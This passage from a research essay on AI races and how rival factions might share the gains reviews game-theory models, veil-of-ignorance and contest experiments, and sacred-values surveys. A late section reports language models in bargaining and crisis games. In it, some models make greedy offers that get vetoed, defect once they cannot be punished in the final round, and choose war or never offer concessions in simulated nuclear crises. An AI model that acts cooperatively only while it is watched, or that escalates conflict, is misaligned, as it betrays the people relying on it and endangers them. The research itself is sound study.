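| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that ignorance was safest. When teams know each other's capabilities, the more capable team always wins, but it has to be reckless enough to stop the other from overtaking it. If the leader has a lead of Δ and chooses safety level s, the other team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning then gives the other team a payoff of at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake it.

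A race with a clear leader is therefore much safer than one between equals. With an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 20% when the leader is 0.8 ahead and 90% when it is 0.1 ahead. Evenly matched rivals already had the most to gain from a deal, and the greater danger of their race gives them another reason to make one.

### Promising the loser a share

Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They didn't model a promise to share the winnings, but its effect follows from their formulas. Suppose two factions agree that whoever wins will give the other a third of everything. If they value their shares linearly, winning is worth 2/3 and losing 1/3, so losing is half as good as winning, which is what an enmity of 0.5 means. If they value their shares by the square root, a promise of one fifth has the same effect.

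The next table gives the risk of disaster when both sides know each other's capability and µ = 1.

| Share promised to the loser | Square-root values | Linear values | Quadratic values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 52% | 63% | 66% |
| 20% | 42% | 56% | 64% |
| One third | 26% | 42% | 56% |
| Half | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The risk that the winner's AI fails breaks the tie between fighting and sharing for linear factions. Before they know who is ahead, each faction has an even chance of winning a winner-take-all race, and the winner's AI has a one in three chance of working, so the race has an expected value of 0.17 for each. An even split is worth 0.5. Factions with quadratic values should also prefer an even split to racing, since the split is worth 0.25 to them, but drawing lots and letting the winner proceed carefully would be worth 0.5.

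Even a leader that is sure to win can gain by sharing. If it is 0.3 ahead and has promised nothing, it has only a 30% chance of getting a working AI. If an agreement obliges the winner to hand over 41%, the laggard no longer gains by trying to overtake, so the leader can take every precaution and keep 59% for certain. For a leader with linear values, the best share to hand over is (1 − Δ)/(2 − Δ), where Δ is its lead, and it keeps 1/(2 − Δ). At any lead below 1, this is better than racing, but a leader that is 0.9 ahead gains almost nothing, 0.91 instead of 0.90. A leader with quadratic values gains only if its lead is less than about 0.3.

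These gains depend on the laggard believing the promise. If it expects the winner to keep everything, enmity stays at 1 and both sides race as before. Forethought suggests that each power might keep a way of disabling the other's capabilities, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile treaty limited defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. But in this model, a believable promise has an advantage over a safety rule because nobody has to inspect precautions that each side takes in its own interest.

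*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reached a similar result with a more detailed model. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, three companies decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. All three companies would lose everything in a catastrophe, but each counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

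| How the companies compete | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving earlier improves the odds of winning the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize goes to a company at random | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |

These companies care only about their average winnings, so dividing the prize equally would slow them down just as much as awarding it at random. Sharing only part of the prize would slow them down less. If the prize made up a quarter of what the companies had at stake instead of half, the risk would be 49%.

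Gan took the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25% instead, removing the reward for speed reduces it to about 10%. So the benefit doesn't depend on extreme danger, though it is much smaller when the danger is lower.

Requiring more safety research has a limited effect while companies are still rewarded for speed. If all three companies had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety research instead of 5%, they would respond by racing faster, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. If one company alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would still devote 35% of their computing power to capability research, down from 50%, and the risk would still be 57%.

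### Why factions might race towards a loss

Racing can be rational even when the race is bad for everyone, including the winner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts resources towards speed, and above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well race and hope to win.

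*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models this reasoning with two states that must each decide whether to deploy an AI that might fail. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of working and deployment costs 10. If it works, the state that deploys first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If it fails, it causes a catastrophe in which both states lose 150. The state that goes first can expect 50 − 75 − 10, or −35. The other can expect −75, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of gaining the 100. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather deploy first than let its rival do so.

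Making the catastrophe worse doesn't reduce the advantage of leading. If it cost each state 300, leading would be worth −110 and following −150, still a difference of 40. Tan calls the conditions under which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to rush. If the leader had to give the follower 40%, leading and following would be equally good in the original example. By Tan's formula, giving the follower 47% would keep both states from rushing to deploy until a working AI was worth 320, the value at which they could expect to break even between them.

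But sharing the prize may not stop a state from racing if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it gives its own AI a 50% chance of working and its rival's 40%. Even if the two agree to split the prize equally, it expects to lose 60 by leading and 70 by following, so it still wants to go first. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. If both states have it, at least one is wrong about being the more careful. The premium is larger when the catastrophe is worse, so the people most worried about AI may have the strongest reason to race.

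Tan's result assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy anyway, and no more safely. But waiting might instead persuade the rival to wait too, leaving both with a payoff of 0. In the original example, waiting is better if the chance of this is above 53%. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 300, a 27% chance is enough. So if the rival might also wait, a worse catastrophe does strengthen the case for waiting.

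### Who would hold back

*Against racing to AGI* rejects the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race.

One argument against racing starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and want to survive. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres before it was finished. An AI that could defeat the armies of superpowers would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to dominate their own country.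 A state would benefit from winning the race only if it avoided all three dangers.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to race because the lead would be decisive. But it doesn't show how large the dangers are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A state that thought all three dangers were small would still be tempted to race against a rival that held back.

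Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be to remove that temptation. Two states choose either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause for maximum safety and go more slowly. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C. When capability matters most and losing is worth nothing, two equally capable states will each pause if the other does, provided C is above 1.6. Neither will pause alone unless C is above 8.9. Sharing the benefits so that losing safely is worth half as much as winning would lower these thresholds to 0.3 and 3.9.

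A clear lead makes the leader more willing to pause than the laggard. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides act alike, and the loser gets nothing. The leader will pause even if its rival races, as long as C is above about 1.4. The laggard won't pause, even if the leader does, until C reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. That can't happen in *Racing to the Precipice* when capabilities are public, because the leader there can choose exactly enough safety to stay ahead, whereas Roussel and his co-authors allow only a full pause or a race.

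Neither model lets factions change course as they watch each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. If each can see at once when the other has stopped, the race can't go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain, and they always do if each also thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops.

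This is compatible with the finding that knowing more makes a race more dangerous, because the information is different. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and so how reckless they have to be, whereas here they learn that a rival has stopped and that they can safely stop too. Inspectors who could confirm a halt without revealing technical progress would therefore be especially useful. However, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

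*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. They can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. In one numerical example, firms always race if the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, provided they care enough about the near future. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping pace are both stable, although both firms would prefer to keep pace. Above 1, racing at every stage is no longer stable. A leader may pause until its rival catches up, because two equals can agree to keep pace with safety. The middle range exists only because each firm's progress takes profits from the other, so an agreement that reduced those losses would narrow it.

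### Risks that the modellers chose

In each of these models, the author chose the rule for how haste increases danger. Nobody has measured how the risk of losing control of a superintelligence depends on the precautions its makers take. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys of researchers' opinions, which can't show how much a pause would reduce the risk.

The assumed relation between precautions and risk can matter as much as the size of the risk. In the simplest case of *Racing to the Precipice*, two bitter rivals that know neither team's capability face a 50% risk of disaster because the chance of success equals s, the level of precaution. If the first few precautions do most of the good, so that the risk is (1 − s)², the same reasoning gives a risk of 38%. If precautions help little until nearly all are in place, so that the chance of success is s², both teams choose full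 safety and the risk is zero. All three rules are plausible, and which one holds determines whether a promised share prevents a disaster or is unnecessary because none would have happened.

Realistic detail doesn't remove this difficulty. Gan adjusted the reward for speed until the companies used half their computing power for capability research, so the model can't be evidence that real companies would use that much. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no reward for speed makes that share an equilibrium.

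Apart from Tan's account of the saviour premium, these models also assume that the factions agree about the danger. But a faction that thinks safety is easy will not expect the prize to shrink, so it will have no reason to share in order to protect it. The models usually treat a disaster as the worst outcome for a faction, or tied for the worst. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. A faction that expected its rival to fill the future with suffering might have that preference, and it would take even greater risks to win.

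Real people may not race for the reasons given in the models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their unsafe choices, which also depended on what their opponents did and on the fear of falling behind.

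## Experiments on choosing behind a veil and on fighting over a prize

Researchers have run experiments on the two choices faction members face in this debate. In some, people try to agree on a rule before they know how it will affect them. In others, people compete for a prize, and researchers measure how much they waste trying to win it. More recently, researchers have run similar games with language models as the players.

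### Choosing an income rule before drawing an income

Beginning in the 1980s, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of students to agree on a rule for distributing income. The groups could choose to maximise the lowest income, as maximin requires, or the average income, as Harsanyi's chooser would. They could also maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or while limiting the gap between rich and poor. The students drew their places in the distribution only after agreeing on a rule, and the experimenters paid them accordingly.

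*Rawls Part III*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, gives results for 83 groups. Ten chose the highest average and one chose the highest minimum (maximin). The other 72 chose something in between, most often the highest average with a guaranteed floor. Indian students in a similar experiment also gave up some average income to raise the minimum, though far less than maximin would require. Individuals may be more divided than groups that must agree. When Michelbach and co-authors asked people to judge income distributions impartially, most weighed several principles at once, but a considerable minority followed maximin.

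Factions could copy the groups' favourite rule by guaranteeing each side a small share and letting the winner take the rest. Suppose that two evenly matched factions guarantee each other 10%, so the winner gets 90%, and that competing destroys nothing.

| How value grows with resources | Even split | 10% guaranteed, winner takes the rest | Winner takes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave (square root) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
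| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Convex (square) | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The guarantee is never the worst of the three options, so it could appeal to factions that aren't sure how their values grow with resources.

It is less clear why the students wanted a floor. A few dollars hardly changes anyone's life, so utility should be nearly linear in money over such small sums. A student who maximised expected utility would therefore have chosen the highest average. Unless the students imagined the incomes as real salaries, they probably gave extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak's cautious chooser does, or thought about the other people in the group.

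The participants also all wanted the same thing, money, and still knew their own moral convictions. A deep ecologist could agree to an income floor without agreeing to give animal welfarists a tenth of the galaxies.

### Insurance or fairness?

People might protect the worst-off because they could end up in that position themselves, or because they think it is fair. For factions, the difference matters most after the contest, because a faction that has won no longer needs to insure itself against losing but may still care about fairness.

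Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people online for a game about harvesting trees. Each participant joined a group of four, in which some players had dense fields of trees and others had sparse ones, and chose a rule for an AI assistant. The assistant could either help the players with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards.

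In the second of five experiments, with 776 people after exclusions, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing the rule that helps the worst-off by 2.6. If half of the informed participants had chosen that rule, about 72% of those behind the veil would have chosen it. In three of the other experiments, the veil multiplied the odds by between 2.2 and 9.3. In the last one, the researchers called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them, and the veil had no clear effect. Part of its usual effect may depend on hearing that one rule helps "the most disadvantaged". Rival factions would probably argue over who deserved that description.

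Weidinger and colleagues think that fairness explains the choices better than fear of risk. In the first experiment, mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, and anyone who had just voted to help the worst-off had an obvious reason to mention fairness. The veil also increased support for helping the worst-off when participants knew that the other players were bots, whose interests they presumably didn't care about.

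Bjerk (2016), in *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Participants' views on redistribution became more extreme as they became more certain of their incomes, which suggests that most had wanted insurance against bad luck. Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt (2013), in *Strategic choices for redistribution and the veil of ignorance*, also found more redistribution behind a veil than when people knew how productive they would be, but either motive could explain this. An experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, cited by Weidinger and colleagues, offers the most direct comparison. People behind the veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves, so insurance was probably not the whole motive.

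### After the veil lifts

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would stand by their choice. After the harvest, they gave each participant a random new field, told them which it was, and asked which rule they would choose for another round. Some people who had benefited from the rule that helped the worst-off now had a good field and would do better under the other rule. In the second experiment, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept the rule that helped the worst-off, compared with 30% of those who had first chosen knowing their position.

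The veil probably accounts for only part of that gap. Many of the informed participants had a poor field when they chose to help the worst-off, so they may have chosen the rule out of self-interest and then dropped it for the same reason. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping the old rule. Even so, about a third of those who had chosen behind the veil switched. A faction that had just won control of the future would have far more to gain from switching.

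Thinking about a veil can also influence people who know their own position. In the footbridge dilemma, relatively few people approve of pushing one person off a bridge to save five from a runaway trolley. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) first asked participants what they would want if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be. This made them more willing to sacrifice one person for five in the ordinary version of the dilemma. The exercise also made people more likely to donate real money to the more effective of two charities.

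*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, a study of the COVID-19 crisis by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, also found that reasoning behind a veil made people's choices less self-interested. Older participants normally opposed giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first, but supported it after reasoning this way. The first experiment had 414 participants, and a replication with 1,276 gave the same result.

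Somebody dies whatever you do on the footbridge, so the worst outcome is the same either way and maximin can't decide between the options. These findings are therefore weaker evidence for Harsanyi over Rawls than they may seem. In the tree game, which favours Rawls, the worst position is better under one rule than the other. The factions' choice resembles the tree game, since a compromise improves the position of whoever would have lost.

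### Paying to win

Economists usually study contests with a game named after Gordon Tullock. Two players compete for a prize of, say, $100. Each decides how much to spend, and neither gets that money back. A player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending.

In equilibrium, each player spends $25. If one player raised this to $26, their chance of winning would go from 50% to just under 51%, so they would pay an extra dollar for an expected gain of about 98 cents. On average, each player wins $50 and pays $25, which leaves them with $25. Splitting the prize without a fight would leave each with $50.

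People in laboratories usually do worse than this. The economist Roman Sheremeta reviewed 30 contest experiments in 2013 and found that median spending was 72% above the equilibrium. If both players overspent by that much, each would pay $43 for an expected $50, and together they would spend $86 competing for $100.

Waste on this scale can make an even split better than a contest, even for convex values. Suppose the costs come out of the resources being fought over, and value grows with the square of resources. If the fight uses up half of them, an even chance of winning the rest is worth 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.125, compared with 0.25 for an even split. The contest is better only if it uses up less than about 29%. An AI race may waste less than a Tullock contest, since some of the spending produces technology that is useful whoever wins. But it could also be far worse if haste led to a catastrophe.

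Some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40% of subjects spent money competing for a prize worth nothing. A person like that gives up the chance to enjoy winning by accepting a split, even if the split gives them more money.

### Turning down a settlement

Overconfidence can also lead people to fight. In *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), Johnson and colleagues found that players generally expected to do better than they did, and that the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

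If two linear factions each think they have a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 70% of the resources and no deal is possible. With square-root values, each would accept 49%, so there would be just enough for both. No deal would be possible even then if each put its own chance above 71%. The surplus calculations in the US–China example assumed that both countries agreed on the odds, so they may overestimate how much room there is for a deal.

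Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, had players bargain before a contest. In one version, players received a proposed division from outside, and fights were no more common between unequal players than between equal ones. When players made their own demands instead, fights were more common if one player was stronger.

A likely reason is that an even split is the obvious choice for equals. When one player is stronger, both may accept that the stronger one should get more but guess differently about how much more. The bargaining rules considered earlier would give a country with a 90% chance of winning anywhere from 70% to 88% of the resources, which leaves a lot of room for incompatible demands. A mediator could help just by naming a figure, especially when one faction is ahead.

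Expectations about growth may also matter. In an experiment by Villeval and co-authors, players chose between keeping the status quo and challenging a rival. They fought most when economic prospects were declining and least when prospects were improving. If the same is true of factions, the wealth that advanced AI could bring should make them more willing to settle. But a faction that expected to be shut out of that wealth would see its own prospects as declining.

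Herbst and colleagues ran a bargaining game in which they paid out whatever division the players agreed on, so even players who refused to settle knew that a settlement would hold. Factions usually couldn't be sure that a settlement between them would hold.

### Language models at the bargaining table

AI agents may negotiate for factions or advise their leaders, so their behavior in games like these matters. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of one model represented three groups. One representative requested a plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and all three had to approve it. Otherwise, each group got a fallback payoff.

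In one game, the fallback was 41 points for the proposer's group and 42 for each of the others. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, the second representative vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer could have offered a plan that gave its own group 57 points and still left the other two better off than under the fallback.

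In each of 60 games played with Qwen3-Next-80B, the representative at risk of a loss asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but only six games ended in such a deal. The number rose to 31 when Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. Choosing at random would have done about as well, because half of the available plans would have benefited everyone. The representatives approved every offer that helped everyone, so the failures came from the proposer's greed or poor judgement.

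Requiring unanimous consent protected the weaker party but produced few deals. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and all 15 came at one group's expense. Only two offers passed when unanimity was required, but both helped all three groups.

Language models reach agreement more reliably in simple trade. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a seller, closed about 92% of the deals from which both sides could gain. That was the lowest rate of any seller, but Gemini took 73% of the surplus in the deals it closed. OpenAI's o3 opened with high demands and then conceded enough to close, so it got both a large share of the surplus and a high deal rate.

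How often models cooperate depends heavily on which company trained them. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. (People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play only once.) Cooperation also changed greatly over several generations of models, falling from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models.

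The models also differed in how they behaved in the last round, when nobody could punish them afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth of ten rounds, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Gemini's pattern is more worrying in a negotiating partner that might win a decisive strategic advantage, because its cooperation in earlier rounds did not indicate what it would do in the last.

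*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a language model could come closer to Rawls's imagined chooser than a person can, because it has no class or material position of its own to protect. Affonso's results make that hope look premature, although they come from a prisoner's dilemma rather than a choice behind a veil. Models from different companies differed more than they should if impartiality were enough to settle how to treat others.

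### Language models in simulated crises

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, designed a game closer to a struggle for permanent control. In each round, the players choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking a peaceful rival and worst by doing nothing while the rival attacks. Both players do better if neither attacks than if both do. The players were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, with 80 games for each set of rules.

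| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

The models differed here too, with GPT-5 fighting in 96% of its games and Sonnet in 33%. Sonnet never fought in two-player games with an unknown number of rounds.

The last row fits the argument that repetition stops helping once players know when the game will end. It also fits Affonso's results better than it might seem, because a single attack was enough for a war here. If two players each have a 57% chance of cooperating in the final round, at least one will defect about two thirds of the time.

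The benefit of communication is harder to interpret. Almost all the wars began in the first round, 51 without messages and 33 with them, but players couldn't read each other's messages until the next round. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from knowing that they would be able to talk, or from the change in their instructions, rather than from anything the other side said.

None of these players could offer a split. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave three models many more options in 21 simulated nuclear crises, including eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash never chose any of these eight in 329 turns. Their mildest move was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of their choices.

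Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It was usually restrained in open-ended games and won none of them, but with a deadline it was willing to escalate much further and won 75% of its games. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Every game ended with a winner, which gave the models little reason to look for a settlement.

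Offering a model only a few fixed answers can hide its willingness to compromise. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what states should do in 151 scenarios. When asked whether to cooperate with an arms-control agreement, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended refusing 69% of the time, while GPT-5.2 recommended cooperating 56% of the time. The researchers then repeated a sample of the questions with "none of the above" added as an option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

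The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked each question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. A leader who asked whether to threaten a nuclear strike might get different advice on asking again.

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released newer models, which none of the experiments covers, and Affonso's results show how much can change between generations. Researchers can't fill this gap by assuming that models behave like people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that only one of twelve models matched the average human offer when dividing a sum with someone who could reject the division. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo reports finding no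 published comparison of models and people in Tullock contests as of May 2026, so it is unclear whether an AI agent would waste less of a faction's resources on fighting than a person would.

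## Surveys and field experiments on what people will trade

To learn how people value sums larger than laboratory prizes, economists study saving, spending and investment. They summarise the results as *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. At 0, an extra dollar is worth the same however rich the person is. At 1, it is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and at 2 it is worth a quarter as much.

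### From household budgets to galaxies

Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, combined 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from how people spread their consumption over time. They found that published estimates are too high on average because some results are more likely to be published than others. After correcting for this, they got an average of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

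A value of 1 means that people value wealth by its logarithm, and Forethought assumed this value in its example of a race between the United States and China. If factions were as risk-averse about the future as people are about their incomes, they would settle for very little. But a small difference in risk aversion matters far more when the stakes are cosmic. The next table compares an even chance of earning $50,000 or $100,000 with an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit in Forethought's example.

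| Relative risk aversion | Sure income that is just as good | Guaranteed units that are just as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | $75,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 (square root) | $72,900 | 2,550 |
| 1 (logarithm) | $70,700 | 100 |
| 2 | $66,700 | 2 |
| 7 | $56,000 | 1.1 |

Raising the coefficient of relative risk aversion from 0.5 to 1 lowers the sure income a person would accept in place of the income gamble by only 3%, but it cuts the guaranteed share of the future a country would accept in place of an even chance of everything from a quarter to 1%. At 2, the country would accept 0.02%, which is hard to believe of any government. A utility curve that fits people's choices over ordinary incomes probably doesn't keep the same shape over a ten-thousandfold range.

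The estimates also describe what people want for themselves. Someone who would never gamble with their salary might still think that a billion happy lives are exactly a thousand times as good as a million. A cautious investor may value extra money less the more they have, which is concavity, or may instead give extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak's cautious chooser does. Either attitude would make a secure share attractive.

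### What people do with more than they need

Forethought describes an argument that great wealth should make people more altruistic. Most people want some things for themselves and some for others. As they spend more on themselves, the value of spending even more falls quickly, while the value they see in helping others falls slowly or not at all. A poor person therefore spends almost everything on themselves, but a rich enough person gives nearly everything away, even if they care only slightly about others.

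Suppose someone values their own consumption by its logarithm and values every dollar they give away the same amount. Suppose also that they care so little about others that they would start giving only once they were consuming $10 million a year. With an income of $1 million they would give nothing, with $100 million they would give 90%, and with $10 billion they would give 99.9%.

Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. It also sees very little correlation between wealth and the proportion people give, and thinks the correlation may even be negative within rich countries.

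The 6% figure is weak evidence, as Forethought says. The return is notional, and some billionaires may be building up their fortunes to give more later. But if the figure is roughly right, either the very rich care much less about others than the person in the example, or their other wants are harder to satisfy than the argument assumes. The second possibility is worse for compromise, because even self-interested values would then be less concave than they look at ordinary incomes.

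Even if very wealthy people spend mostly on the wants whose returns diminish most slowly, those wants may not be altruistic. Forethought imagines people who want ever more shrines to their own image, or more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. Wants like the second are especially hard to reconcile, because two rivals can't each have more than the other, however much there is to share.

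### Trades that people refuse to consider

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied *sacred values*, which a community treats as so important that its members refuse to weigh them against ordinary goods. A *taboo trade-off* exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, usually money.

In the first experiment, researchers recruited 127 students from campus political groups and classified 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxist socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. Their outrage averaged 4.48 out of 7 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. But the 12 libertarians were hardly bothered by either kind.

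Groups disagree about what is sacred, so one faction may be able to give another something the other holds sacred while giving up little itself. But the way the two sides reach the deal can matter as much as its terms. In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. Outrage was lowest, at 1.5 out of 7, when he quickly chose the transplant. It rose to about 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought, and was highest, at 5.7, when he thought for a long time and then chose the other needs.

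Other participants read about a director who had one liver for two dying boys, and they thought better of him if he took a long time to decide. People seem to accept that someone may have to choose between two sacred things, but want them to take the choice seriously. A faction's leader could therefore lose support merely by considering an offer of resources for something sacred, but might win respect by agonising over a choice between two sacred commitments.

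These answers may not predict what people would do. Tetlock and colleagues noted that a community can call a value infinitely important while its members' choices show otherwise.

### Offering money for peace

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested how people living with a real conflict react to taboo trade-offs. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

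All the participants opposed compromise on the issues studied. The researchers used the term "moral absolutists" for those who rejected it no matter how much it would benefit their people. They then showed each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first contained only the painful compromise, the second added a material benefit, and in the third the other side also gave up something it held sacred. Each group considered deals on two issues, and the table shows one of them.

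| Group | Absolutists | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 46% | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | about 80% | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
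| Students | 54% | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Participants who were not absolutists opposed the deal less when it came with a benefit, as a bargaining model would predict. Absolutists reacted to the added benefit with more anger and disgust, and more support for violent opposition. The benefit didn't have to be cash; in some versions it was a life of peace and prosperity.

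Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut by about half the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. They cut the odds that a settler would strongly support a violent response by three quarters. The concessions added almost nothing material. The settlers' deal, for example, already said that Israel would not take in any refugees. The concessions also didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so the absolutists were probably responding to the gesture itself.

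In *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008), Atran and Axelrod argue that people take an offer of money for something sacred as an insult, so a larger offer can be less acceptable than a smaller one. In their interviews, families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers found 10,000 dinars acceptable compensation for a bomber's family, 100,000 less acceptable, and a million much less acceptable still. A small payment replaced a lost wage or a demolished house, but a large one made it look as if the bomber had died for money.

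One objection is that sacred values are only "pseudo-sacred". Nobody can devote all their time and money to one value, so everyone must trade it off against something, and people who refuse an offer may simply be waiting for a better one. Atran and Axelrod reply that anyone can reinterpret a refusal this way afterwards, but that doesn't help to predict it. The experiments partly support them. An offer of a billion dollars a year didn't reduce absolutists' anger, though it should have if they were only bargaining for more. But a symbolic concession did reduce it, so their values weren't beyond all trade. Tomasik similarly concludes that a compromise with such people needs more than one kind of concession.

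### Do the findings hold up?

The same researchers and their collaborators also looked for the effect in *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), which asked 75 Iranians about a deal to end Iran's nuclear programme. Adding $40 billion to the deal made those who held the programme sacred predict more public anger, but there were only eight of them, split between two versions.

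A larger online study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010), had 1,997 Iranian participants. Of the 1,418 who answered questions about nuclear energy, 14% said that Iran shouldn't stop its programme however great the benefits. Offering this group $40 billion or threatening sanctions lowered their approval of a deal and made them predict more anger. Of the other 579, who answered questions about nuclear weapons, 13% held the weapons programme sacred, but neither money nor threats had a clear effect on their answers.

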